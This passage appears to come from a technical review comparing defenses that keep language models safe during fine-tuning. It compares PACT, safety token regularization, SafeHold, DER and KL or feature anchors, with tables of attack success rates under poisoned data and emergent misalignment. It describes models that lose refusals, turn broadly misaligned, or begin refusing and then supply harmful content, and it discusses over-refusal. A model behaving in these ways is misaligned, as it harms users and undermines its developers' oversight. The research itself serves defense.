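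### A brake on the opening tokens

To limit this damage, they replaced the usual training loss. For the token yₜ at position t of a training answer, the new loss is

(2/βₜ) × log(1 + exp(βₜΔₜ)), where Δₜ = log p₀(yₜ) − log p(yₜ)

The token's probability is p₀ under the reference model and p under the model in training. When the two are equal, the gradient is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. Once training has made the token r times as probable as it was, the gradient is 2/(1 + r^β) times the ordinary one. The table gives this fraction.

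| β | Twice as probable | Ten times as probable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 48% |
| 2 | 40% | 2% |

Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. The loss can slow a rise in a token's probability but never pulls the probability back down. It uses only the downstream data and is computed only from the probabilities of the tokens in the training answer, not the probabilities of the whole vocabulary.

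The constraint has no effect at the first step, when the two models are still identical, and a single large step could do harm. So they also warmed up the learning rate, raising it gradually over the first ten steps. An ablation on Llama-2-7B-Chat separates the effects of the two measures.

| Training data | ASR, plain | ASR, warm-up only | ASR, brake only | ASR, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
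| Obedience examples | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |
| Harmful examples with a trigger phrase | 90.9% | 80.5% | 9.7% | 10.9% |
| Summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| Grade-school math | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |

Constraining the output probabilities is essential when the fine-tuning data is hostile. On harmless data, learning-rate warm-up alone protected safety almost as well as the two measures together. It also didn't reduce math accuracy, whereas using both lowered it from 41.7% to 37.4%. The paper's main results compare both measures with plain fine-tuning without warm-up, so they overstate how much the constraint helps on harmless data. Other studies of harmless fine-tuning could have the same problem if their unprotected baseline starts at the full learning rate.

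Restricting the strong setting to the opening tokens matters for learning the new task. With β = 2 at every position, the ASR after training on harmful examples was 0.5%, but math accuracy fell to 2.1%, from 25.5% before fine-tuning. With β = 0.1 at every position, the model learned the math, but the ASR after training on harmful examples was 86.2%.

### PACT

In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) present a method called PACT, which selects entries in the vocabulary instead of positions in the answer. To find the tokens that matter for safety, they have the safety-trained model answer harmful requests, then run both that model and its base model over the answers. At each position, they subtract the base model's probability for every token from the safety-trained model's. They then average each token's differences and keep the 50 tokens with the highest averages. For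 Qwen2.5-7B, the top ten include "I", "cannot", "provide" and "assistant", but also "or" and a comma.

These tokens do affect refusals. Adding 5 to their logits lowered the attack success rate of the Qwen2.5-7B base model from 33.5% to 0.5%, while blocking them raised it to 41.5%. Doing the same to random tokens changed the rate by at most 1.5 points. But the test used only harmful requests, and a model pushed this strongly toward "cannot" might also refuse harmless ones.

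During fine-tuning, PACT computes a KL divergence over only the 50 safety tokens, at every answer token in the downstream data. It rescales the reference model's probabilities for these 50 tokens to add up to 1. If it does the same for the model in training, as a KL divergence normally requires, the penalty preserves the safety tokens' relative probabilities but not their total probability. Fine-tuning could then cut "I" from 0.6 to 0.06 and "cannot" from 0.3 to 0.03 without any penalty.

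PACT also multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by that token's score from the selection step, but doesn't do this for the model in training. The penalty is therefore above zero even before training begins, and it pushes the model toward the highest-scoring tokens instead of only anchoring it to the reference model. This may help explain why Llama-3.1-8B answered 9.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench before fine-tuning on poisoned math data and none afterward.

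The last component deals with poisoned data. Given a harmful request and the first half of a compliant answer, the reference model may assign little probability to refusal tokens, leaving little refusal behavior to preserve. Wang and colleagues therefore run the reference model again on the answer alone and mix the two sets of logits. The weight on the second set is supposed to rise when an example looks harmful. But the formula limits that weight to between about 27% and 73% at the early positions, so the second set also has substantial weight on harmless examples.

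An ablation on news-topic classification, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data, adds the components one at a time.

| Penalty | ASR on HarmBench | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| KL over the full vocabulary | 73.0% | 89.3% |
| KL over the 50 safety tokens | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| With tokens weighted by score | 51.5% | 89.2% |
| With the second reading mixed in | 10.5% | 88.7% |
| With the mixing reduced at later positions | 13.5% | 89.1% |

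Selecting the tokens, the paper's central idea, accounts for only 4 of the 60 points gained on this benchmark, though it added 11 points on another. The second reading accounts for 41 of the 60. The explanation for this gain fits later positions better than the first position, where no compliant text has appeared yet and the request itself is the reason to refuse.

PACT protected refusals better than the constraint on opening tokens did in the main experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the same share of poisoned data. Each cell gives the HarmBench ASR, then task accuracy.

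| Task | Plain fine-tuning | Brake on opening tokens | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math | 94.5% / 81.7% | 80.0% / 56.0% | 29.5% / 80.9% |
| Movie reviews | 95.0% / 95.9% | 45.5% / 92.3% | 20.5% / 92.8% |
| News topics | 95.0% / 89.9% | 45.5% / 89.3% | 13.5% / 89.1% |

The original model's ASR was 7.0%, so PACT doesn't fully return the model to that level. Math accuracy was 56.6% before fine-tuning, so the model learned no math with the brake. PACT lowers accuracy by 0.8 to 3.1 points here, takes 1.6 times as long as plain fine-tuning and uses 1.8 times the memory.

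There is little evidence on harmless data. Plain fine-tuning on news topics without poisoned examples left the ASR at 8.0%, so there was almost no room for improvement. PACT lowered it to 6.0% but reduced accuracy from 90.9% to 88.6%.

### Safety token regularization

A simpler method needs no base model and no search for tokens. Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, look at the stock phrases that safety-trained models use to refuse and pick the common words "I", "cannot" and "can't" by hand. Their method, safety token regularization (STR), adds up the squared changes in these tokens' logits at every position of the downstream data:

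penalty = Σ over positions and safety tokens of (new logit − reference logit)²

Most of their experiments anchor just one word. The table shows the share of responses that a safety classifier flagged as harmful.

| Model and training data | Plain LoRA | Anchor on "I" | Anchor on "cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 31.7% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 14.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
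| Llama 2 7B, 100 harmful examples | 62.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, 100 harmful examples | 47.3% | 13.5% | 7.7% |

The Alpaca rows use LoRA at rank 32. Anchoring "I" and "cannot" together lowered the last figure to 4.0%, below the model's 12.7% before fine-tuning.

STR did little harm to performance on the new task. On Alpaca, the loss on held-out examples rose from 0.79 to at most 0.81. On commonsense questions, STR scored 67.8% at rank 16 and plain LoRA scored 66.8%. At rank 32, plain LoRA fell to 50.8% while STR scored 67.5%. Bach and Tran conclude that the penalty stabilizes training, which seems right. But the unprotected runs at higher ranks were training poorly, and a lower learning rate might have fixed them as well. Each training step took 1.34 times as long as with plain LoRA.

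The strength λ is harder to set than these results suggest. Bach and Tran generally used larger values for high-risk data and smaller ones for harmless data, so a developer would need some idea of which kind a customer has uploaded.

If the unembedding matrix stays frozen, as it usually does under LoRA, STR's penalty for one token is (wₖ·Δh)², where wₖ is that token's row of the matrix and Δh is the change in the final hidden state. STR is therefore also a selective feature anchor, which holds the final hidden state in place along one direction per token. This makes it less surprising that holding the logit of "I" steady on ordinary instructions preserves refusals of harmful ones.

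Holding a logit in place also doesn't hold its probability in place. If the logits for refusing and complying are 2 and 0, the refusal probability is 0.88. If fine-tuning then raises the complying logit to 4, the refusal probability falls to 0.12, but the penalty on the refusal logit is zero because that logit hasn't changed.

Bach and Tran also tried anchoring random tokens, and this made the model safer too. So at least part of the benefit comes from restricting the final hidden state in general, not from what the tokens mean. They compare this restriction to regularization in continual learning and say the mechanism is uncertain.

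### Wording or judgment?

An anchor on refusal phrases may preserve a model's use of those phrases without preserving its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Refusal phrases are also an imperfect stand-in for safety. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* checked 91,090 answers to harmful prompts, both against a list of refusal patterns and with Llama Guard. About one in ten (8,917) matched no refusal pattern but were rated safe by Llama Guard. One of them advised being respectful and kind to others online. A penalty on "I" and "cannot" does not directly protect such answers.

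How well refusal-token probabilities identify harmful requests also varies by model. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) tried to detect harmful requests using only these probabilities. On Qwen3-8B, this method caught 93.2% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 7.0% of harmless ones. It worked poorly on Qwen2-7B, even though both models use the same 22 refusal tokens, because Qwen2's refusal patterns overlapped more with its responses to harmless requests.

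*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, the study behind SafeHold, provides the best test of the objection. It trained code models on 300 harmful examples, after which three of them complied with at least 97% of harmful requests in one benchmark. Linear classifiers could still separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly using the models' late-layer hidden states. The models retained the information needed to judge requests, but their answers no longer reflected it. This favors anchoring outputs, since an anchor that preserved only the information would not have prevented the failure.

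But the same study found that a refusal opening does not guarantee a safe answer. A Qwen model trained on harmful code had an initial refusal probability above 0.9 on 32 of the test requests. On 22 of them, it began to refuse and then gave harmful content. Any method that holds only the start of an answer in place has this weakness, including an anchor on the final hidden state at the last prompt token.

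SafeHold therefore applies a full-vocabulary KL penalty at the first response token of eight fixed harmful prompts, and also trains the model to continue those prompts with one complete, two-sentence refusal. The table gives averages over five models and three benchmarks of harmful coding requests. The judge scored answers by what followed the opening, so an answer that began with a refusal but then provided malware counted as a successful attack.

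| Training on 300 harmful examples | ASR |
|---|---|
| No defense | 95.1% |
| KL at the first response token | 71.9% |
| The same, plus training on the first token of the refusal | 61.7% |
| Training on the full refusal, no KL | 43.3% |
| KL and the full refusal (SafeHold) | 23.1% |

The original models' ASR was already 52.0%, so SafeHold made them safer than they had been. A stronger KL penalty could not replace the full refusal. On Llama-3.1-8B, raising the penalty's strength from 0.6 to 1.5 lowered the ASR from 76.7% to 47.2%, but at a strength of 3 the ASR rose to 92.4%.

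SafeHold's training repeats a single refusal text, yet the resulting models fully refused just 2.7% of harmless requests that look dangerous, compared with 4.3% for the original models. Models that had learned only to recite a refusal would presumably recite it to harmless requests as well, so training on fixed wording doesn't have to destroy a model's ability to tell harmless requests from harmful ones. This comparison is harder to trust because the undefended models behaved strangely, refusing 59.0% of the same harmless requests while complying with nearly all the harmful ones.

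Neither the PACT paper nor the STR paper measured over-refusal. Wang and colleagues tested PACT with training data in which "I'm sorry, I can't help you." came before persuasive jailbreak material. Its ASR on HarmBench rose only from 1.5% to 5.5%, compared with 95.0% for plain fine-tuning. This shows that the penalty remains largely effective when the training data contains refusal phrases, but a model that refused everything would also have had a low ASR. Bach and Tran measured some of their results by searching for refusal phrases, which favors a method that preserves those phrases, though the results in the table above came from a classifier.

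The objection is weaker for harmless fine-tuning, because a refusal that still begins the same way probably continues as before. The developer can't rely on this when the data is hostile.

### After the penalty is lifted

Even if an output anchor works throughout fine-tuning, someone may later train the model again without it. The clearest evidence of this risk comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training on bad examples in a narrow domain can lead to broad misbehavior.

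A KL penalty suppresses emergent misalignment well during training. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on subtly harmful answers in several fields and computed a full-vocabulary KL penalty on the same data. The columns on general questions show the share of misaligned answers to questions unrelated to the training data.

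| Training data | General questions: plain → KL | Same field: plain → KL |
|---|---|---|
| Legal advice | 25.3% → 2.2% | 22.7% → 8.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% → 1.6% | 51.7% → 35.8% |
| Security advice | 26.3% → 2.0% | 16.8% → 6.6% |

The penalty also reduced the bad advice itself, so part of its success comes from the model learning less of its training data. Later training can still teach the model what it has not yet learned.

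Kaczér and colleagues describe the defense as fragile, citing *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) by Soligo and colleagues. That study found that after training with a KL penalty, minimal further training without it was enough for the misalignment to spread beyond the narrow task. Soligo and colleagues explain that general misalignment takes a smaller change in the weights than misalignment in one field only, and is more stable. On this account, the KL penalty blocks the easier solution only while it is applied, and gradient descent can reach that solution just as easily once the penalty is removed.

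That is a serious problem for models with published weights, which anyone can train further without the penalty. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can apply the penalty every time, as long as the customer never receives the weights.

Two other experiments suggest that the effect of an anchor doesn't always disappear so quickly. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) studied how a model picks up another model's traits from data that never mentions them. They told one model to love a certain animal, had it write solutions to math problems, and trained a copy of the original model on them. Plain fine-tuning raised the probability of naming that animal as a favorite by an average of 3.3 percentage points. With a KL penalty that stayed at full strength for the first of three passes and then faded to zero, the rise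 was 0.9 points, and the model kept nearly all its gains in math. Dropping the penalty abruptly after the first pass also worked well, but applying it only in the last pass worked worse.

The trait therefore didn't return quickly, although the training data still carried it. But Yanagisawa and colleagues averaged the probability over all of training, which would partly hide a late rise. A preference for owls or dragons also influences a model much less than thousands of examples of bad advice do.

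In the other experiment, the early-phase version of ProCon, Du and colleagues lifted the penalty on the refusal direction before the main fine-tuning, and Llama 2 still ended up much safer than after plain fine-tuning. Their data was harmless, so nothing in the unprotected phase rewarded compliance with harmful requests, whereas the narrow task in the experiment by Soligo and colleagues was itself harmful. Whether protection outlasts the penalty may therefore depend mostly on the later data. An early anchor could be enough for a customer with ordinary data but fail if the data keeps training the model toward harmful behavior.

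## Which anchor does best when they are tested side by side?

Much of the evidence so far comes from teams testing their own method against a few others. Two studies compared several existing anchors on the same models and data, and their results differ on feature anchors. Alssum and colleagues found that one feature anchor preserved nearly all of a model's refusals after harmless fine-tuning, while Kaczér and colleagues found that another did nothing to prevent emergent misalignment. The two studies measured different harms, and the second anchor may also have been too weak to have any effect.

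### Continual-learning methods on harmless data

Alssum and colleagues safety-trained the base versions of Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B on 5,000 harmful requests with detailed refusals and 5,000 harmless prompts that look dangerous. They then fine-tuned the models with LoRA for three passes on 5,000 grade-school math problems, 5,000 movie reviews or 10,000 Python tasks. They raised the learning rate gradually over the first tenth of training, so a missing warm-up can't explain the damage they measured.

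One study compared EWC with five other methods. The method labeled LwF in that study is the feature anchor on the final hidden state. It uses only the downstream data, so it needs no safety examples during fine-tuning.

Dark experience replay (DER) stores some safety examples together with the logits z that the safety-trained model produced on them. The store held 250 examples for math and movie reviews and 500 for code, or 5% of the downstream data. If f(x) stands for the current model's logits on a stored example, the penalty is

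λ ‖f(x) − z‖²

Average gradient episodic memory (A-GEM) stores safety examples too, but uses them only to check each training step. It computes the gradient g of the loss on the new data and the gradient s of the loss on the stored examples. If gᵀs is negative, a step that helps the new task would make the model worse on the safety examples, so A-GEM replaces g with

g − (gᵀs / ‖s‖²) s

Suppose s is (1, 0). A task gradient of (−3, 4) becomes (0, 4), while (3, 4) stays the same because that step would also improve safety. SafeAnchor's strict projection would set the first coordinate to zero in both cases.

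Refresh Learning trains on the stored safety examples alongside the new data. Before each update, it takes a small, noisy step that partly undoes what the model has learned, which is meant to clear out unimportant information. MagMax leaves training unchanged and is applied after fine-tuning. For each weight, it compares the change from the base model after safety training with the change after fine-tuning, and keeps the larger one.

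The table gives results for Llama 2 7B on harmless data. Each cell shows the attack success rate (ASR), averaged over three sets of harmful requests, followed by accuracy on the new task.

| Method | Math | Movie reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% / 24.8% | 6.2% / 95.4% | 46.4% / 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% / 23.8% | 1.6% / 92.2% | 8.7% / 8.5% |
| MagMax | 16.0% / 22.8% | 2.2% / 90.4% | 9.3% / 14.6% |
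| Feature anchor ("LwF") | 2.7% / 20.4% | 2.1% / 94.5% | 4.3% / 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% / 22.6% | 1.6% / 95.4% | 0.4% / 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% / 22.0% | 0.7% / 94.4% | 0.5% / 18.9% |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2% / 22.0% | 0.2% / 87.3% | 0.0% / 20.1% |

The three methods that keep safety examples were the safest or tied for safest on every task, and the feature anchor came close without using safety examples. Using only math problems, it still reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 66.0% to 2.7%. This is better than the image experiments would suggest, because anchoring only the last layer on the new data gave little protection in those experiments.

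The feature anchor also had the lowest math accuracy, 4.4 points below plain fine-tuning. The math test has 500 problems, so gaps of two or three points between methods could be due to chance.

EWC did badly in two ways. On math it learned almost as much as plain fine-tuning but still answered 44.8% of the harmful requests. On code it kept most of its refusals but solved only 14 of the 164 test problems, compared with 34 for plain fine-tuning. This could be because the penalty was too weak for math and too strong for code. Alssum and colleagues don't report EWC at several penalty strengths, so a better setting may exist. They attribute the low code score to EWC's known difficulty in balancing old and new learning.

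### How DER differs from the feature anchor

DER is closer to a feature anchor than its name suggests. If the unembedding matrix W stays frozen and the final hidden state changes by Δh, the two penalties are

DER: ‖WΔh‖² on stored safety examples

feature anchor: ‖Δh‖² on the downstream data

Both anchors hold the final hidden state in place. DER puts more weight on the directions that move the logits, and it uses harmful requests instead of math problems. This comparison can't separate the effects of those two differences. The prompts probably matter more, because Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR) used the plain distance on harmful requests and also held up well against poisoned data.

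DER had another advantage here because its stored examples came from the dataset that Alssum and colleagues had used for safety training, so they matched the behavior DER was meant to preserve. A company that trained its own model would have such data, but someone fine-tuning a published model usually wouldn't.

### Poisoned data

Alssum and colleagues next added harmful requests with compliant answers to the downstream data. They kept the total number of examples fixed, so adding more harmful examples left fewer math problems. The table shows the ASR of Llama 2 7B after training on math.

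| Share of poisoned data | Plain | Feature anchor | DER | Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.0% | 2.8% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10% | 76.7% | 2.7% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 20% | 83.3% | 55.6% | 3.5% | 3.9% |
| 30% | 84.8% | 59.9% | 4.8% | 7.1% |

DER's ASR rose slowly as the share of poison increased, while the feature anchor's protection collapsed somewhere between 10% and 20% poison. Alssum and colleagues suggest that matching a reference model becomes hard to optimize when the new data is very different from that model's training data.

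The choice of prompts may also explain the result. The feature anchor is computed on the training data, so when that data includes a harmful example, the ordinary loss trains the model to comply while the anchor opposes that change on the same tokens. The outcome depends on which term is stronger. DER applies its penalty to a separate set of requests paired with refusals, which stays the same even if the customer's data contains harmful examples.

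A-GEM also did worse with poisoned data. When 10% of the data was poisoned, its ASR was 16.6% on math, 15.0% on movie reviews and 6.8% on code, compared with less than 2% on each with clean data. A-GEM checks only whether a step would raise the average loss on the stored examples, and this check is accurate only for small steps.

The study also tested Safe LoRA and SafeInstr, which mixes safety examples into the training data. At 10% poison, SafeInstr had an ASR between 5.8% and 7.2% on the three tasks, while Safe LoRA had an ASR of 24.4% on math, 35.5% on code and 72.4% on movie reviews.

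### Can the feature anchor's figures be right?

The feature anchor's ASRs in the study's main results for clean data are identical to those for 10% poisoned data: 2.7% on math, 2.1% on movie reviews and 4.3% on code. Its accuracies on math and movie reviews match too. These should be separate training runs on different data, and none of the other methods has even one matching ASR. A copying error seems the most likely explanation, and the published results don't show which set would be correct. (The 2.8% in the table above comes from a later table in the same paper, which differs slightly from the main one.)

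The conclusion about clean data is safer than the one about 10% poison. An anchor that held at 10% would presumably also hold at 0%, so the ASR on clean data is probably low whichever set is wrong. If the true ASR at 10% is higher, the collapse at 20% would also be less sudden than it looks.

The over-refusal results add to the doubt. Alssum and colleagues measured how often the models trained on 10% poisoned data refused harmless prompts that look dangerous.

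| Method | Math | Movie reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Feature anchor | 3.0% | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| DER | 14.4% | 8.9% | 16.1% |
| Lisa | 18.0% | 8.5% | 23.5% |

On these figures, the feature anchor has the best balance because it refuses nearly every harmful request and hardly any harmless ones. But a model that had lost much of its safety training would also refuse few harmless requests, as the plain model does.

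Results for the other two models are somewhat reassuring. The paper doesn't give the share of poisoned data for these runs, but its default is 10%. Each cell shows the ASR after math training, followed by math accuracy.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 83.7% / 49.8% | 78.8% / 30.4% |
| Feature anchor | 12.5% / 36.6% | 11.1% / 28.2% |
| DER | 7.1% / 48.2% | 4.0% / 32.6% |
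| Lisa | 19.5% / 48.4% | 0.6% / 21.0% |

If these runs did use 10% poison, the feature anchor protected two models at that level, though less than DER did. It also lowered Mistral's math accuracy by 13 points, while DER lowered it by less than two. DER's results are the most convincing in the study because they hold across three models, three tasks and every level of poison. Cutting DER's stored examples from 250 to 50 raised its ASR on poisoned math data only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

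Alssum and colleagues attribute DER's over-refusal to the extra safety data, but DER may only have preserved refusals that the safety-trained model already made. They don't report how often that model refused these prompts before fine-tuning. If it refused about 15% of them, DER didn't add to the over-refusal. In the replay experiments by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, anchoring logits changed behavior least, and training on written refusals caused the most over-refusal, which is consistent with this explanation.

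### Anchors against emergent misalignment

Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on 5,400 subtly harmful answers in one of four fields (code, law, medicine or security). They then asked the model 24 open-ended questions unrelated to the training data. GPT-4o mini scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

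They also asked 30 held-out questions from the field the model had trained on. On these questions, they count it against a method if it reduces harmful answers. A developer wouldn't want those answers either, but the answers show whether the method lets a model learn what is in its training data.

The study's version of LDIFS penalizes the squared distance between the hidden states of the original and fine-tuned models, at every fifth layer and every token of the training data. The output KL penalty uses the same data. The study also tests mixing in 5% ordinary, harmless requests with good answers. A later version, published at ICML 2026, adds a more selective form of this mixing. It runs the original model and several deliberately misaligned models over a pool of candidate examples, uses the differences between the models to pick the most useful examples, and removes refusals.

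The averages below cover all four fields. The last column gives the share of answers to general questions that scored below 50 for coherence.

| Method | Legal data: general questions | Legal data: legal questions | Average: general | Average: same field | Average: incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 25.3% | 22.7% | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| LDIFS | 26.8% | 22.0% | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
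| Safe LoRA | 19.7% | 9.6% | 10.8% | 20.5% | 3.3% |
| Output KL | 2.2% | 8.7% | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Good examples mixed in | 2.3% | 21.2% | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| Selected good examples mixed in | 0.8% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |
| Persona-vector steering | 1.0% | 3.9% | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |

LDIFS scored almost the same as plain fine-tuning on every measure. Output KL removed over 90% of the broad misalignment, but also about half of the harmful answers in the trained field. Mixing in good examples removed nearly as much broad misalignment and left the narrow behavior intact, but it didn't reduce the incoherence caused by training on bad answers. Selecting which examples to mix in helped with both the broad misalignment and the incoherence.

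Most of these scores come from single training runs. With the same setting on legal data, output KL scored 2.2% in this comparison and 3.0% in another part of the study, so differences of one percentage point mean little.

Selected examples also lost their lead on a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. Broad misalignment after medical training was 35.4% without protection, 7.9% with selected examples and 2.5% with KL. After legal training, selected examples did better than KL, with 4.0% misalignment compared with 5.8%. When Kaczér and colleagues raised the share of selected examples from 5% to 50%, misalignment after medical training fell to 0.4%. They did not test LDIFS on the larger model.

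### Steering and inoculation

Persona-vector steering changes the hidden states during training instead of penalizing their movement. It adds a persona vector, which is a direction associated with a character trait. Kaczér and colleagues multiplied the vector for "evil" by a strength α, added it to the hidden states at layer 20 throughout training, and removed it afterward. Because the added vector already supplies the trait, this is meant to reduce how much training builds the trait into the weights.

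At α = 5, steering gave the lowest average misalignment of any method in the table, but its effect on learning was inconsistent. After training on insecure code, the model still gave harmful answers to 51.3% of coding questions, about as many as without steering. After legal training, steering reduced the share of harmful answers to legal questions from 22.7% to 3.9%. With a weaker vector (α = 1) on the coding data, only 0.7% of general answers counted as misaligned, but 55% were incoherent and so could not count as misaligned.

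Inoculation prompting adds an instruction such as "You are an evil, malicious assistant" to the training prompts and leaves it out when people use the model. The model can then learn to behave badly when told to, without learning to do so in general. On Qwen2.5-32B, it lowered broad misalignment after legal training from 40.8% to 4.5% and harmful answers to legal questions from 31.3% to 14.9%. After training on insecure code, it kept nearly all the narrow behavior and lowered broad misalignment from 4.2% to 1.6%, but incoherent answers rose from 9.2% to 15.7%.

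Neither method is an anchor, because neither compares the model with a reference copy. Both also require the developer to know what kind of bad behavior to expect.

### How much learning does safety cost?

Output KL can look very good or nearly useless depending on its strength, λ. The table shows the share of harmful answers at several values of λ, first for general questions and then for questions in the trained field.

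| Training data | No penalty | λ = 0.03 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% / 51.6% | 0.5% / 50.2% | 0.4% / 25.7% | 0.0% / 7.5% |
| Legal | 25.3% / 22.7% | 18.4% / 19.6% | 3.0% / 9.2% | 0.0% / 0.6% |
| Medical | 19.8% / 51.7% | 10.3% / 52.5% | 1.6% / 35.8% | 0.0% / 6.6% |
| Security | 26.3% / 16.8% | 13.8% / 15.1% | 2.0% / 6.6% | 0.1% / 3.5% |

At λ = 0.03, the model learned nearly everything in the coding data, and broad misalignment almost disappeared. On medical and security data, about half of the broad misalignment remained. On legal data, KL removed most of the broad misalignment only at a strength that also removed most of the narrow behavior. So KL does more than slow learning, but how much more depends on the data. This fits the finding by Soligo and colleagues that a KL penalty can lead a model to the narrow solution.

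To measure how much each method hinders learning from harmless data, Kaczér and colleagues invented an arithmetic task that redefines the operators. In the easiest changed version, plus means times and times means plus, so 4 + 2 is 8. Two harder versions change all four operators. They also used reading questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, in which the model has to find the answer in a passage.

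| Method | Normal arithmetic | + and × swapped | Two pairs swapped | All four rotated | Faroese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 40.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 37.0% | 30.0% | 34.3% | 37.7% | 41.6% |
| Output KL, λ = 0.1 | 48.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 44.6% |
| LDIFS, λ = 0.1 | 36.0% | 29.4% | 34.9% | 37.7% | 39.5% |
| Good examples mixed in, 5% | 36.2% | 29.4% | 36.7% | 37.0% | 43.9% |

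With the KL penalty, the model learned none of the redefined arithmetic, but it learned the Faroese task at least as well as without the penalty. This is probably because the reference model's confidence differed between the two tasks. It presumably gave 6 a very high probability as the answer to 4 + 2, so learning to answer 8 would incur a large penalty. It couldn't answer the Faroese questions correctly, but it probably didn't strongly favor particular wrong answers, so learning the correct ones would incur a smaller penalty.

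A real customer is more likely to fine-tune a model on something like the Faroese task than on new rules for addition. But some legitimate fine-tuning, such as teaching a house style that contradicts common usage, requires a model to reverse a confident habit, and KL could fail there.

The results were similar with reinforcement learning. Kaczér and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen2.5-3B to reason before answering grade-school math problems, and accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7%. With a KL penalty, it reached 87.7% at a strength of 0.1 but only 61.3% at a strength of 1. Mixing in 5% good examples gave 91.3%, and inoculation prompting gave 91.0%. Steering with the evil vector removed the gain, leaving accuracy at 66.0% with a weak vector and 38.3% with a strong one. Yet steering improved the Faroese results from 40.7% to 48.9% over five runs, which the researchers can't fully explain.

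### Was LDIFS too weak to matter?

LDIFS barely hurt performance on any of these tasks, and it stayed within a point of plain fine-tuning on all three versions of redefined arithmetic. This suggests that the penalty may not have really held hidden states in place, because doing so at five or so depths should make redefined arithmetic at least a little harder to learn.

Kaczér and colleagues also tried five penalty strengths, from 0.01 to 1. On legal data, broad misalignment was 26.8%, 26.0%, 26.9%, 25.3% and 26.8%, in order of increasing strength. Harmful answers to legal questions stayed between 20.4% and 22.2%. If this penalty had influenced training, a hundredfold increase should have changed the results. Over the same range, KL went from having almost no effect to blocking training altogether. Kaczér and colleagues interpreted the flat results as low sensitivity to the setting and chose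 the largest value, without testing any above 1.

The formula in the paper makes this more puzzling. It sums the squared differences over all coordinates, layers and tokens. A hidden state in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 coordinates. If each one moved by only 0.1, the penalty for a 200-token example at five layers would be

0.1² × 3,584 × 5 × 200 ≈ 36,000

The ordinary training loss is typically around 1 per token, so at λ = 1 such a penalty would have frozen the model. If the code averages the squared differences instead, as standard functions do by default, the same movement gives a penalty of 0.01, which could have little effect on training.

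The KL results may reflect a scaling problem in the other direction. If the reference model is certain of the old answer and the penalty is KL(p₀ ‖ p), the combined loss on that token is lowest when the new answer has probability 1/(1 + λ). At λ = 0.1 that is 91%, so the model should still have learned the redefined arithmetic. But if the code averages the ordinary loss over tokens and sums the KL over them, then for a 50-token answer a nominal λ of 0.1 has the effect of λ = 5, and the best probability for the new answer drops to 17%.

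Both explanations are inferences from the published results. Kaczér and colleagues have released their code, and checking how it normalizes the two penalties would show whether the explanations are right. If they are, the study compares a strong output anchor with a very weak feature anchor.

The formula for the language-model version also omits Mukhoti and colleagues' scaling of features to a fixed length, so its strength settings aren't comparable with their setting of 10.

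The feature anchor in the safety study was strong enough to affect training, because it lowered Mistral's math accuracy by 13 points.

### Other reasons the two results might differ

Even a stronger LDIFS might have failed, because the two studies differ in several other ways.

The first study anchored the final hidden state, while LDIFS anchored every fifth layer. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so the last anchored layer was probably the 25th. Fine-tuning could still change the three layers after it so that they produce different answers from the same features. In the SBR experiments, an anchor two layers before the end protected refusals far less than one at the end. This could explain why LDIFS did not prevent misalignment, but it wouldn't explain why varying its strength made no difference.

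The training data also differed greatly. The feature anchor did well when the data was harmless math but failed once a fifth of the examples were harmful. In the misalignment experiments, every example was bad. An anchor computed on such data opposes the training objective throughout, and strengthening it might only produce the same tradeoff between safety and learning as KL.

The best anchor may also depend on the type of harm, since fine-tuning can make a model broadly misaligned without any loss of refusals. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) constrains a fixed set of internal features that control this emergent misalignment. Across six kinds of training data, this reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% without lowering performance on the target task. With prolonged fine-tuning the misalignment returned, apparently through other features or layers.

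Soligo and colleagues also found that models trained on different bad datasets develop the same linear representation of general misalignment. An anchor on that representation alone would be far more selective than LDIFS. LDIFS's failure therefore isn't evidence that feature anchors in general can't prevent this harm.

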